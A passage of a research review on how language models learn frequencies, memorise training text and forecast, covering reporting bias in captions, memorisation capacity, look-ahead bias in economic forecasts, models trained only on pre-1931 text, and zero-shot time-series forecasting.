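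The prompt may explain part of this success. It began "It is known that most", followed by the name of the object, and Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how people use the word "most". Writers may often mention green bananas, but they seldom write that most bananas are green. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM model reached only 42.6 percent. Examples about other objects contain little information about bananas, so they may have helped by showing that the answer should be a typical colour. They may also just have made the task clearer, since PaLM did poorly without examples on other tests too.

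Either way, the colour result shows that a large model can give an answer that differs from the most common phrase in text. The accuracy score counts only the model's top choice, so it doesn't measure whether the model has learned how frequent each colour is.

The selection formula suggests why some distinctions should be easier to learn than others. If an event never happens, f is zero and there can be no true reports of it, however interesting it would be. If an event is merely unlikely, a high reporting rate can make it look common. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found a gap of this kind in *Event knowledge in large language models*, which compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences. The largest model, MPT, with 30 billion parameters, gave possible events such as "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than impossible ones such as "The laptop bought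 the teacher" in 97 percent of pairs. It gave likely events, such as a nanny tutoring a boy, a higher probability than the reverse in only 84 percent of pairs, compared with 95 percent for people. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias as one difficulty in learning about events from text, but their experiment didn't isolate it. Larger models did better on the likely events, though none closed the gap.

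### What captions leave out

Text often mentions the colour of bananas but gives a distorted picture of it. Sometimes writers leave out a whole kind of information, whatever the facts are. A photograph's caption records what the picture shows, but few people would write in one that a cat is to the left of a dog or that there are no parrots.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such information is in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They estimate that 0.1 percent of the captions describe where things are relative to each other, 0.1 percent mention what is absent, 0.2 percent place the scene before or after an event, and 1.7 percent give the number of objects.

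They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, which differed in size, amount of data and length of training. Larger versions with more data did no better on positions or on before and after, and hardly any better on absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. When the models had to choose among four descriptions of where an object was, all five sizes were right 26 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

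Changing the instructions given to caption writers greatly changed what they wrote down. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, a widely used dataset, 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for this information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The instructions raised r in the formula without changing what the photographs showed. Training an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, raised its counting accuracy from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Training it on the same number of ordinary examples instead raised its accuracy to 50.7 percent.

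The paper's title is broader than its evidence. The scaling test covers one family of models trained on one kind of caption. Qwen2-VL, which has only 7 billion parameters but was trained on different data, scored 98.3 percent on positions. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on positions but only 64.7 percent on absence. These models date from 2024, and because their makers haven't published the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better captions and how much from scale.

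### Evidence that models hold the true frequencies

A pretrained model is trained on census tables as well as news, so it might give accurate frequencies when a prompt calls for them. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using ten sets of American statistics about health, work, education, crime and other subjects. They asked about an individual, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and calculated the frequency from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". They also asked the model directly for the probability.

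A model scores 0 if it does no better than giving every answer the same probability, and 100 if its figures are statistically indistinguishable from the real data. On questions involving a single characteristic, such as age, the best models averaged 22 when asked about individuals and 41 when asked for the probability. Models therefore seem to give more accurate frequencies when a prompt calls for a statistic than when it calls for a single answer.

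Even so, the scores are low. On a set of harder questions combining two to five characteristics, a rule that gave everyone the true national average scored 46. Measured against this rule, every model in the study would score close to zero. Plečko and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that language models don't contain this kind of knowledge, since the scores were above zero and the models are now more than a year old. The models did best on arrests, the census, degrees and occupations. The exact tables for three of these four are on public websites, as one would expect if the models learned the frequencies from complete records. But the researchers found no sign that models did better on questions they were likely to have seen in training.

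Opinion surveys show a similar difference between the two ways of asking. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. When GPT-4 wrote out the percentages for each answer, its error was 0.23. The probabilities it gave to the answers themselves had an error of 0.55, worse than the 0.36 from treating all answers as equally likely. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most general-purpose models, though models trained specially on human behaviour tended to do better when simulating people than when describing them. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the two methods give different most common answers for a large fraction of questions.

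This may not show that the model knows the true frequencies but repeats the biased ones found in text. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. In 200 separate attempts it always answered A, although it could describe the 70–30 split correctly. The prompt had stated the frequencies, so reporting bias can't have caused the error.

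Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. In the open model OLMo-2, the average error on such tasks was 0.24 after pretraining and rose at every later stage, reaching 0.44. An assistant's answers are therefore a poor guide to the frequencies it learned in pretraining. The same caution applies to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), in which models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in over 80 percent of the stories for 35 occupations, while men were for only 5. These proportions are far from American labour statistics. But the models were asked for stories, not a representative sample of workers, and training after pretraining may also have changed the proportions.

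These studies show that models can often state frequencies more accurately than they reproduce them, but none of them compares a pretrained model's predictions for the same event in a selected record and a complete one. Researchers could do this with drug trials by giving a model the opening of a journal article and the opening of an FDA review, both about trials completed after its knowledge cutoff, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to a positive result. If publication habits haven't changed since Turner and colleagues studied them, a model that had learned both rates would assign about 94 percent for the article and 51 percent for the review.

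## Remembering reported outcomes versus modelling what produced them

A fair test on drug trials needs trials completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model may have read the results of earlier ones. It could then predict a positive result by recalling it, without having learned anything about drugs or journals. Log loss rewards recalling a result and inferring it equally, and the difference shows only on outcomes that weren't in the model's training text.

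### Ten thousand temperatures

Suppose a station with cold winters and hot summers has logged 10,000 daily temperatures in whole degrees, about 27 years of them. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 degrees. A predictor that knows only the average and the spread, and assumes a bell curve, has an average loss of

log₂(10 × √(2πe)) ≈ 5.4 bits

per reading, or about 53,700 bits for the whole log.

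A model that has learned the seasons predicts low readings in January and high ones in July. If its errors have a standard deviation of only 3 degrees, putting 3 in place of 10 in the formula gives 3.6 bits per reading. Over the whole log, the model saves about 17,400 bits. It needs very few numbers, such as the yearly average, the size of the seasonal swing and the date of the peak. The same seasonal curve will save about as much per reading next year, and with small adjustments it will work for other stations with a similar climate.

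The remaining 36,300 bits come from day-to-day weather. If the model can't predict any of this but stores how far each day's temperature was from the seasonal curve, its loss on the log falls to zero, which is below the entropy floor. This is possible because the stored differences are information that isn't in the context. They might help predict a neighbouring station's readings for the same days, but they don't help predict next year's temperatures or a distant station's readings.

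A model could also ignore the seasons and store all 53,700 bits, but that would use more capacity. Learning the seasonal curve leaves fewer bits to store, so a network with limited capacity benefits from learning the curve and storing only what the curve doesn't predict.

### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small transformers can store by training them on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences contain no pattern, so a network can lower its loss only by storing them. The amount stored rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. An earlier study, using a different method, had estimated about 2 bits.

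At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the day-to-day weather in the example would take about 10,000 parameters, or one for each reading. A model with 8 billion parameters could store nearly 800,000 such logs if it stored nothing else. But Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. By their estimate, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Most of its improvement in predicting the training text must therefore come from patterns that many texts share.

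Morris and colleagues use the term "unintended memorization" for the information a model stores about a particular text beyond what a good model of the source would contain. In the temperature example, this is the 36,300 bits, while the seasonal curve counts as generalisation. When they trained networks on web text, the networks memorised small datasets and began to improve on new text only once the dataset exceeded their capacity. One theory they offer is that a network without room to store every text separately has to share information between texts.

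The networks trained on the largest datasets could still continue some training passages word for word, but they did the same for unseen passages at nearly the same rate. A correct continuation therefore doesn't prove that a network memorised the passage.

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from networks with at most 20 million parameters, which were trained on the same sequences hundreds of times. A weather log may appear only once in pretraining. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurred more often in training, and when the prompt includes more of it.

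In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link a model's errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to how many of those facts appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to make errors on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. They rely on the old statistical idea that the share of facts seen only once indicates how much the sample has missed. Nothing else in the text reveals a missing birthday, so even the best predictor has a loss of about 8.5 bits on it. If its probabilities reflect this uncertainty and it has to name a date, it will usually be wrong.

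Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts everyday posts about who ate what with article titles. Perhaps half of these posts occur only once. Titles tend to appear many times, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent them.

Recorded outcomes likewise vary in how many texts report them. Thousands of texts give the score of a World Cup final, while a village's temperature on a particular Tuesday may appear in only one. Storing outcomes therefore helps a model most with famous ones, which researchers are also most likely to use when they test forecasts.

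### Forecasts of outcomes the model has already read

Look-ahead bias is apparent forecasting skill that comes from having already seen the outcome, or later text shaped by it. It is a serious problem for economists who want to test a language model on decades of past data, because the model has already trained on text about those decades.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that how well the model would have forecast those years cannot be determined from its answers. They compare the real model with an imaginary one trained the same way, but only on information available up to some date. The economist wants the imaginary model's forecast but can only get the real model's, perhaps after instructing it to ignore everything after that date.

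The real model's answer cannot rule out any forecast by the imaginary model. Suppose the real model correctly predicts that the economy will grow by more than 2.5 percent. It may have followed the instruction, in which case the imaginary model would have made the same prediction, or it may have retrieved the stored outcome, in which case the imaginary model could have predicted anything. A wrong answer is no more informative, because the real model may be imitating a forecaster of the time, using stored information about what forecasters then believed.

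When a model is trained further to make it forget an outcome, its outputs don't show whether the training removed the information or only suppressed it. Failing to extract an outcome from a model doesn't prove that the outcome is absent, because another prompt might succeed. Tests of memory therefore give only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on assuming almost nothing about how the two models are related. An economist willing to assume that models store little about rarely mentioned events could still learn something from forecasts of such events. The proof shows that the model's answers about old outcomes can't measure its skill without further assumptions, not that the model lacks skill.

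The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. If a model's training data covers the 2008 crash, that can skew its judgment of whether a 2007 article about house prices is optimistic. Counting the article's words doesn't carry this risk, because later events don't change the answer.

### Telling a model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also measured how much OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, had stored. They asked it for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and about 300 after it. They calculated the average error and how often the answers moved in the right direction from one day to the next.

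| Prompt | Error before cutoff | Error after | Direction right before | Direction right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.6% | 16.9% | 81% | 46% |
| Date and the two previous closing values | 0.5% | 0.6% | 81% | 54% |
| Date, with an instruction to use no knowledge from after the previous day | 0.8% | 17.2% | 70% | 42% |

When the prompt included the two previous values, the error was almost the same before and after the cutoff. An index rarely moves far in a day, so a very simple model of the source is enough to get the level nearly right. The direction of the movement is much harder to predict, and stored outcomes made a large difference there.

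Recall also depended on how prominent a company was. For month-end share prices between 2014 and the cutoff, the average error was 3.2 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2 percent for the smallest. We would expect this if the model mostly stores what appears repeatedly in its training text.

Telling the model to ignore later knowledge had little effect on the index test. The researchers also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it for quarterly figures on American economic growth. They counted a figure as right if it was on the correct side of 2.5 percent. GPT-4o was right for 97.6 percent of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of those after it, so the pretended cutoff made no difference. It was right for only 40 percent of the quarters after its real cutoff.

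The 40 percent is based on at most six quarters, and in the same period GPT-4o's figures always moved in the right direction. The 98.0 percent comes from a version with the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. When the user's message repeated it, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and was right for 69 percent of the other 13. The more insistent instruction changed its behaviour, but according to the researchers' own proof, nobody can tell from these answers whether it had stopped using what it knew or was only acting as if it had. The index test covers far more dates and is better evidence that an instruction can fail.

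Removing names and dates from the prompt is another common precaution. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. One transcript, with its names, numbers, places and dates masked, still mentioned design centres, a retail division and production held up by a large order. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018.

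Across many masked calls, the model named the company in all of Apple's calls and 31 percent of small companies' calls. It was much worse at dates, identifying the exact quarter for 93 percent of Apple's calls but only 1 percent of Microsoft's. From single masked headlines about companies in the largest tenth, it named the right company 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for guessing. Masking therefore works better on short, generic text, though such text also gives a forecaster less information.

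### What the errors reveal

A very accurate forecast may come from memory or skill, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of look-ahead bias. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) examined errors instead. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, for quarterly economic statistics going back to the Second World War. It recalled unemployment and inflation quite precisely, but missed many short swings in economic growth and industrial production.

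GPT-4o had done much better on growth. The two studies used different models and prompts. They also differed in the period covered: the GPT-4o test with a pretended cutoff used growth over a whole year, while Crane and colleagues asked for growth in a single quarter, expressed as an annual rate, which varies much more.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of each quarter's growth and revise it later. Whether researchers asked for the first estimate or the revised figure, Claude's answers were a blend of the two. This is probably because the training text contains several values for the same quarter, often without a clear date, and a model that averages over them will match none exactly. Forecasters at the time could not have known the revisions, so an error towards the revised figure suggests that the model used later information.

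Crane and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the model's answer for one quarter drifted towards the figures for later quarters, even when they told it to ignore the future. The dates it gave for an agency's release of a statistic were often roughly right but could be off by a few days. On a typical day, the model had a good chance of treating at least one major statistic as already public when it wasn't. Someone using it to imitate a past forecaster would therefore sometimes give that forecaster figures that hadn't been released yet.

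### Changing the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, gave models a few statistics about the American economy and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the true date, such as 15 May 2005. Another gave the same statistics but a false date, 15 February 2030. Both told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A model that follows this instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same apart from random variation. The test therefore requires no judgement about how accurate is too accurate.

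The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each prompt at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth, and every model failed on all three variables. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8 percent, inflation 3.7 percent and the central bank's interest rate 1 percent. When the prompt gave the true date, the models mostly treated these numbers as the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. When it gave the date as 2030, they gave more weight to inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for the true date often looked like ordinary economic reasoning, with no mention of later events. Only the comparison with the fake date suggested that the model had used more than the numbers in the prompt.

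Failing this test doesn't always mean that a model used the outcome. The forbidden period began three years before the forecast date, and Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events from those three years, which a real forecaster would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the explanations and found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date. In a version of the test that allowed knowledge up to that date, Qwen3's inflation forecast for August 2008 cited the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

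The year 2030 might also affect a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, the researchers set the cutoff close to the models' release and varied the date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but most of these changes were much smaller than the gaps between true and fake dates. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model has no look-ahead bias, since future information could affect both forecasts equally.

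### Asking only for the outcome

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measure how much probability a model assigns to a definite outcome when it has nothing to base a forecast on. They give the model a company's name and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure, lookahead propensity, is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down".

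In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its share price rose as much as 318 percent the next day. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. The model's average propensity across all company-days in 2020 was about 0.88. Its knowledge cutoff was December 2023, and its propensity stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024.

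A high propensity shows that a model may have stored an outcome, but the stored outcome might still not affect a forecast based on a news headline. Gao and colleagues describe the possible effect with a simple model. Write the outcome as Y = μ + ε, where μ is the best forecast from the information available at the time and ε is the surprise. The language model's forecast is then

μ + γLε,

where L is how strongly it has stored this outcome and γ is how much stored outcomes leak into its forecasts. The average squared error is the variance of ε multiplied by (1 − γL)². If half of the surprise leaks in, the squared error falls to a quarter of its honest value, although the model has become no better at forecasting.

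If γ is above zero, forecasts should be more accurate where the propensity is higher. Gao and colleagues tested this on 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. When the propensity was one standard deviation higher, the link between the forecast and the next day's return was stronger by about 32 percent of its average strength. The increase was 12 percent when the model used earnings calls to forecast how much companies would invest.

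Another possible explanation is that heavily reported days are easier to forecast, even for someone who doesn't know the outcome. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappears in 2024, but the propensity was then close to zero for every company, so there was almost no variation to test. A better argument for memory is that, in the years before the cutoff, the model's answers to the question without a headline predicted returns by themselves, even though that prompt contained nothing from which to forecast a particular day's return.

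### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building something like the imaginary model in the proof. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) describes an early series of models, each trained on text up to a given date. Other groups have since trained families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest of these have 4 billion parameters, so a test on them measures the skill of small models, not the much larger ones people want to use.

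A model called talkie has a much earlier training cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then calculated its log loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The average loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

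Part of the rise in this curve is the difference between remembering and predicting, because talkie could have read about the events before 1931 but not the later ones. Another part comes from the wording. The curve may also reflect limits on how far ahead talkie can predict, since the world should become harder to predict as it moves further from 1930, and beyond some point the model may have no useful expectations.

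Talkie would have a high loss on the description "Astronauts land on the moon" even if it gave a moon landing a high probability, because hardly anyone used the word "astronaut" before 1931. Levine and colleagues took the idea for their measure from work on language models that represent time. One paper in that work, *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026), stresses that vocabulary, the meanings of words and the stories people tell all change. The curve combines the effects of these changes with how improbable the events were to the model.

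Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They tested talkie and other historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. The historical models' loss began to rise around their cutoffs, while the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events. So the later descriptions aren't harder for every model. But Llama's training data covers both the later events and the later language, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the historical models' rise in loss.

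Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much the style of language can affect a model's score. They took a multiple-choice test about everyday activities and removed questions that required modern knowledge, which barely changed the scores. Then they had a modern model rewrite a subset of the remaining questions in the style of about 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. Talkie's score hardly changed, perhaps because prose from 1930 is closer to modern English. Changes in language over time may therefore distort Talkie's curve less than those of models with earlier cutoffs, at least where the vocabulary isn't new.

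Text from after the cutoff that gets into the training data has the opposite effect, because it makes later events less surprising. A scanned old book may have a modern introduction, and a modern document may have the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of the laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks could partly explain why the rise is clearest in the 1950s and 1960s rather than immediately after 1930, although a gradual build-up of new vocabulary could produce the same delay.

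Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date journals. One leak was about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the other was about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Their filter used the main date in the catalogue, which for a journal can be the year of its first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore let in volumes published many decades later.

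They also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave the correct year and some further information for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff. It did so for none of the 1,025 later events, and gave correct information without the right year for at most 0.9 percent of them. This suggests that leaks are rare, but a model that recalls only a third of the events meant to be in its training data will also fail to recall many that were included by accident.

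Comparing the loss on a true description with the loss on a false one in the same words would remove most of the language problem. "Truman defeats Dewey" and "Dewey defeats Truman" contain the same names and the same verb, so the difference between their losses would depend mainly on which result the model predicts. Leaked text would still be a problem, and many events have no natural false version that uses the same words.

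The talkie team also trained a model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation, according to talkie-lm's listing for *talkie 13b*. In notes published with the code, talkie-lm warns that the two models' training texts differ in subject matter as well as period. Differences between the models' answers therefore don't all come from the date of the text.

Old text is more clearly useful for testing skills it couldn't contain examples of. Models trained on text from before 1931 sometimes wrote a correct new program in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. One model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues report that all the successes were one-line programs or small changes to the examples.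 This ability is modest, but the models can hardly have memorised these programs from their training text.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The model would have to produce a new law and not just accurate predictions. The network with accurate orbits and nonsensical forces showed why that distinction matters. The training text would also have to be free of any leaked physics books from the 1920s. Talkie's cutoff is far too late, and TypewriterLM's is two years too late. TypewriterLM also lacks the ability, since it correctly answers 28 percent of a set of difficult school science questions, and guessing among four answers would give 25 percent.

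## Forecasting number series with models trained on text

A language model can't have memorised a series of numbers recorded after its training ended, so if it continues the series well, it must be using something more general than stored outcomes. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving language models a row of numbers, like the temperature column of a weather log without the rest of the log, and asking for the next ones. They call this zero-shot forecasting because the prompt contains the history of the series but the model isn't trained on it.

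Models trained on text turned out to be fairly good at forecasting number series, and it wasn't clear why. The network's design might account for most of their accuracy. Alternatively, a network might learn methods from text that also work on numbers, or facts about the quantities that the numbers measure.

### How LLMTime forecasts a series

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, a method that only prepares the numbers and leaves the language model unchanged. Many later studies take it as their starting point.

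LLMTime first divides every value by a high percentile of the series rather than its maximum, so that most values lie below 1 but a few in the history exceed it. Those few have an extra digit, which shows the model that larger values are possible.

The next step is to write each digit as a separate token. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. To prevent this, LLMTime puts spaces between the digits. It also puts a comma between readings and drops the decimal point, since every value has the same number of decimals. With two decimals, the readings 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". LLaMA models already give each digit its own token, and the extra spaces made their forecasts worse.

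The language model then generates separate continuations of the text, typically 20. The forecast at each time step is the median of these continuations, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

The digit probabilities also define a probability density, which allows a comparison with ordinary statistical forecasts. Suppose the next value is 0.537. The model gives the first digit, 5, a probability of 0.6. Given the 5, it gives 3 a probability of 0.5, and given both, it gives 7 a probability of 0.2. The value therefore lies between 0.537 and 0.538 with probability

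0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

LLMTime spreads this probability evenly over the interval. The interval is 0.001 wide, so the density there is 0.06 / 0.001 = 60. For a value with n decimals, the density is 10ⁿ times the product of the digit probabilities. LLMTime also has to undo the rescaling to express the density in the original units. If it had divided temperatures by 20, the interval would run from 10.74 to 10.76 °C, and the density would be 3 per degree.

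A forecast built this way can have almost any shape. If a cold front may or may not arrive within the hour, a good forecast has one peak near 12 °C and another near 7 °C. A bell curve has only one peak, but a model that predicts digits can give high probability to both values.

### Results, and why GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B on three collections containing 29 datasets. Its average absolute error was the lowest or second lowest in each collection, even though the competing methods had trained on the data. It did even better on scores that take uncertainty into account, and beat every other method overall on a collection of eight series, including one of airline passenger numbers. It also did well on series that were too recent for the models to have read.

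Later tests were less favourable. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, argue that LLMTime's original competitors were weak. Newer specialised models were more accurate, as were linear formulas fitted only to the numbers in the prompt. On a weather dataset, the average error on a standardised scale was 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for LLaMA-3.1 70B and 0.14 for the better of two linear formulas. To save money, Park and colleagues scored only the last stretch of each series in this test, so the exact figures are uncertain.

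GPT-4 was much better at language than GPT-3, but its forecasts on the eight series were clearly worse. Gruver and colleagues give two likely reasons: they couldn't easily make GPT-4's tokenizer split a series into single digits, and GPT-4 had been further trained to act as an assistant, which can make a model's probabilities less accurate. GPT-4 still did well on clean mathematical curves and had most trouble with noisy data, where accurate probabilities matter more.

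LLaMA-2 allows a cleaner test of the effect of assistant training because each size comes as both a plain predictor and a chat model, with the same tokenizer. The chat versions generally forecast worse. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2 matched stated frequencies best straight after pretraining.

### A preference for simple patterns

Infinitely many rules fit any finite series of numbers. Gruver and colleagues think that text models forecast well because they give higher probability to continuations that follow simple rules. To continue the series 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, a model only has to add 1.4 again. The tendency to repeat, which often spoils a model's prose, gives the right answer of 1.0 for the series 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6.

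In one experiment, researchers generated a series from x + cos(x) with a little noise and used a program to find formulas of varying complexity that fitted its first 70 percent. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from fairly simple formulas that still fitted well, rather than from very simple ones, which missed the wave, or very complex ones, which fitted the noise. When a series combined several patterns, GPT-3 only sometimes continued it correctly.

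Noise makes simple patterns harder to recognise. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves almost perfectly, but its error rose sharply when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. They also added noise to real series from many fields and removed some of the values. The table gives the average absolute error.

| Forecaster | Original series | Random noise added | Values missing |
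|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Linear formula fitted to the prompt | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the original series, the language models were about as accurate as the linear formula. Noise and missing values hardly affected the formula but made the language models less accurate. Smoothing the series first or giving the models a longer history helped only a little.

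Park and colleagues suspect that representing numbers as tokens is part of the problem. Going from 0.500 to 0.499 barely changes the value, but it changes all three decimal digits in a language model's input. If they are right, the weakness comes from how numbers are represented and not from what the model learned from text. Sensitivity to small changes matters for most records, because the last digit of a measurement is partly noise, even with a good thermometer.

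### Copying what happened last time

A forecaster can also do well without finding any rule. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a program that finds the earlier stretch of a series most similar to its last few values and copies what came next. Given a weather log that ends with this morning's readings, it would find the most similar earlier morning and use that afternoon's readings as its forecast.

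Researchers compared forecasting by copying from past values with six models trained on large collections of time series. The test used 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly, and gave each forecaster 512 past values. Copying had the lowest average error and used about a million times less computation than Chronos, one of the six models. It also had the lowest error on real recordings of electronic circuits (0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.43 for the models) and of hearts (0.62, compared with 0.68 to 0.87).

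Chronos itself often forecasts by copying. It beat the copying program on short histories, partly because it can continue a trend. The program can't, because a series that keeps rising never returns to its earlier values.

Zhang and Gilpin suggest that copying also explains why text models can forecast numbers. Trained transformers contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "cold front" has appeared in a text, such a circuit makes "front" more likely after the next "cold", and it would work the same way on digits.

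That account is plausible, but Zhang and Gilpin didn't run any text models. It would also give text only a modest role, because a transformer can learn to copy without prose, as Chronos did by training on time series.

### Whether the models infer the dynamics

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, tested whether a text model can learn the rule behind a series. They generated new series of about 1,000 values each from known rules, so the model couldn't have memorised them. They then compared LLaMA-2's probabilities for the next value with the true probabilities.

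One rule was the logistic map, a simple model of population growth, with noise added at each step:

x′ = f(x + ε), where f(x) = 3.9x(1 − x).

Here x is the current value, x′ is the next one and ε is a small random disturbance. The disturbance has almost no effect when x is near 0.5, because the curve is flat there, but it roughly triples when x is near 0.1, because the curve is steep. A forecaster therefore has to adjust both its best guess and its uncertainty to the current value. LLaMA-2 did both, and its probabilities moved closer to the true ones as the history grew. With a long history, it beat a small neural network trained on the same values.

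A model could produce this result without finding the formula, despite the title's claim that language models learn governing principles. It could collect the values that followed every earlier value near 0.1. With enough examples, these would give the right average and spread. Dai and colleagues found something similar in Qwen-3-1.7B, whose predictions depended mostly on weighted statistics of recent observations.

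Zhang and Gilpin show that pure copying also improves steadily with longer histories, so this improvement doesn't show whether a model does more than copy. In a history of length L, the distance to the best earlier match shrinks roughly in proportion to L^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. If d is 2, a history four times as long roughly halves both the distance and the forecast error.

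A random walk separates the two explanations better. Its rule is very simple, with each value equal to the previous one plus a random step, but the series keeps drifting into new ranges. LLaMA-2's accuracy on random walks stopped improving after about 100 values, which Liu and colleagues attribute to this drift. A model that had learned the rule wouldn't need to have seen the new range, so the result suggests that LLaMA-2 relied on similar moments in the past.

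The researchers leave open how much LLaMA-2's training on language contributed. The ability must come from pretraining, because the weights came entirely from it, but pretraining text includes tables, program output and logs of measurements as well as prose. To find out whether prose alone would be enough, someone would have to train a model on text without such records.

### Removing the language model

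Other researchers have built language models into larger forecasting systems. In these systems, a trainable layer turns stretches of the series into vectors, which the language model takes as input instead of digits. Another trainable layer turns the model's output into a forecast.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three such systems and made three versions of each without the language model. One version connected the first layer directly to the last, and the other two put a single small, untrained network component between those layers. They then trained each version on the series.

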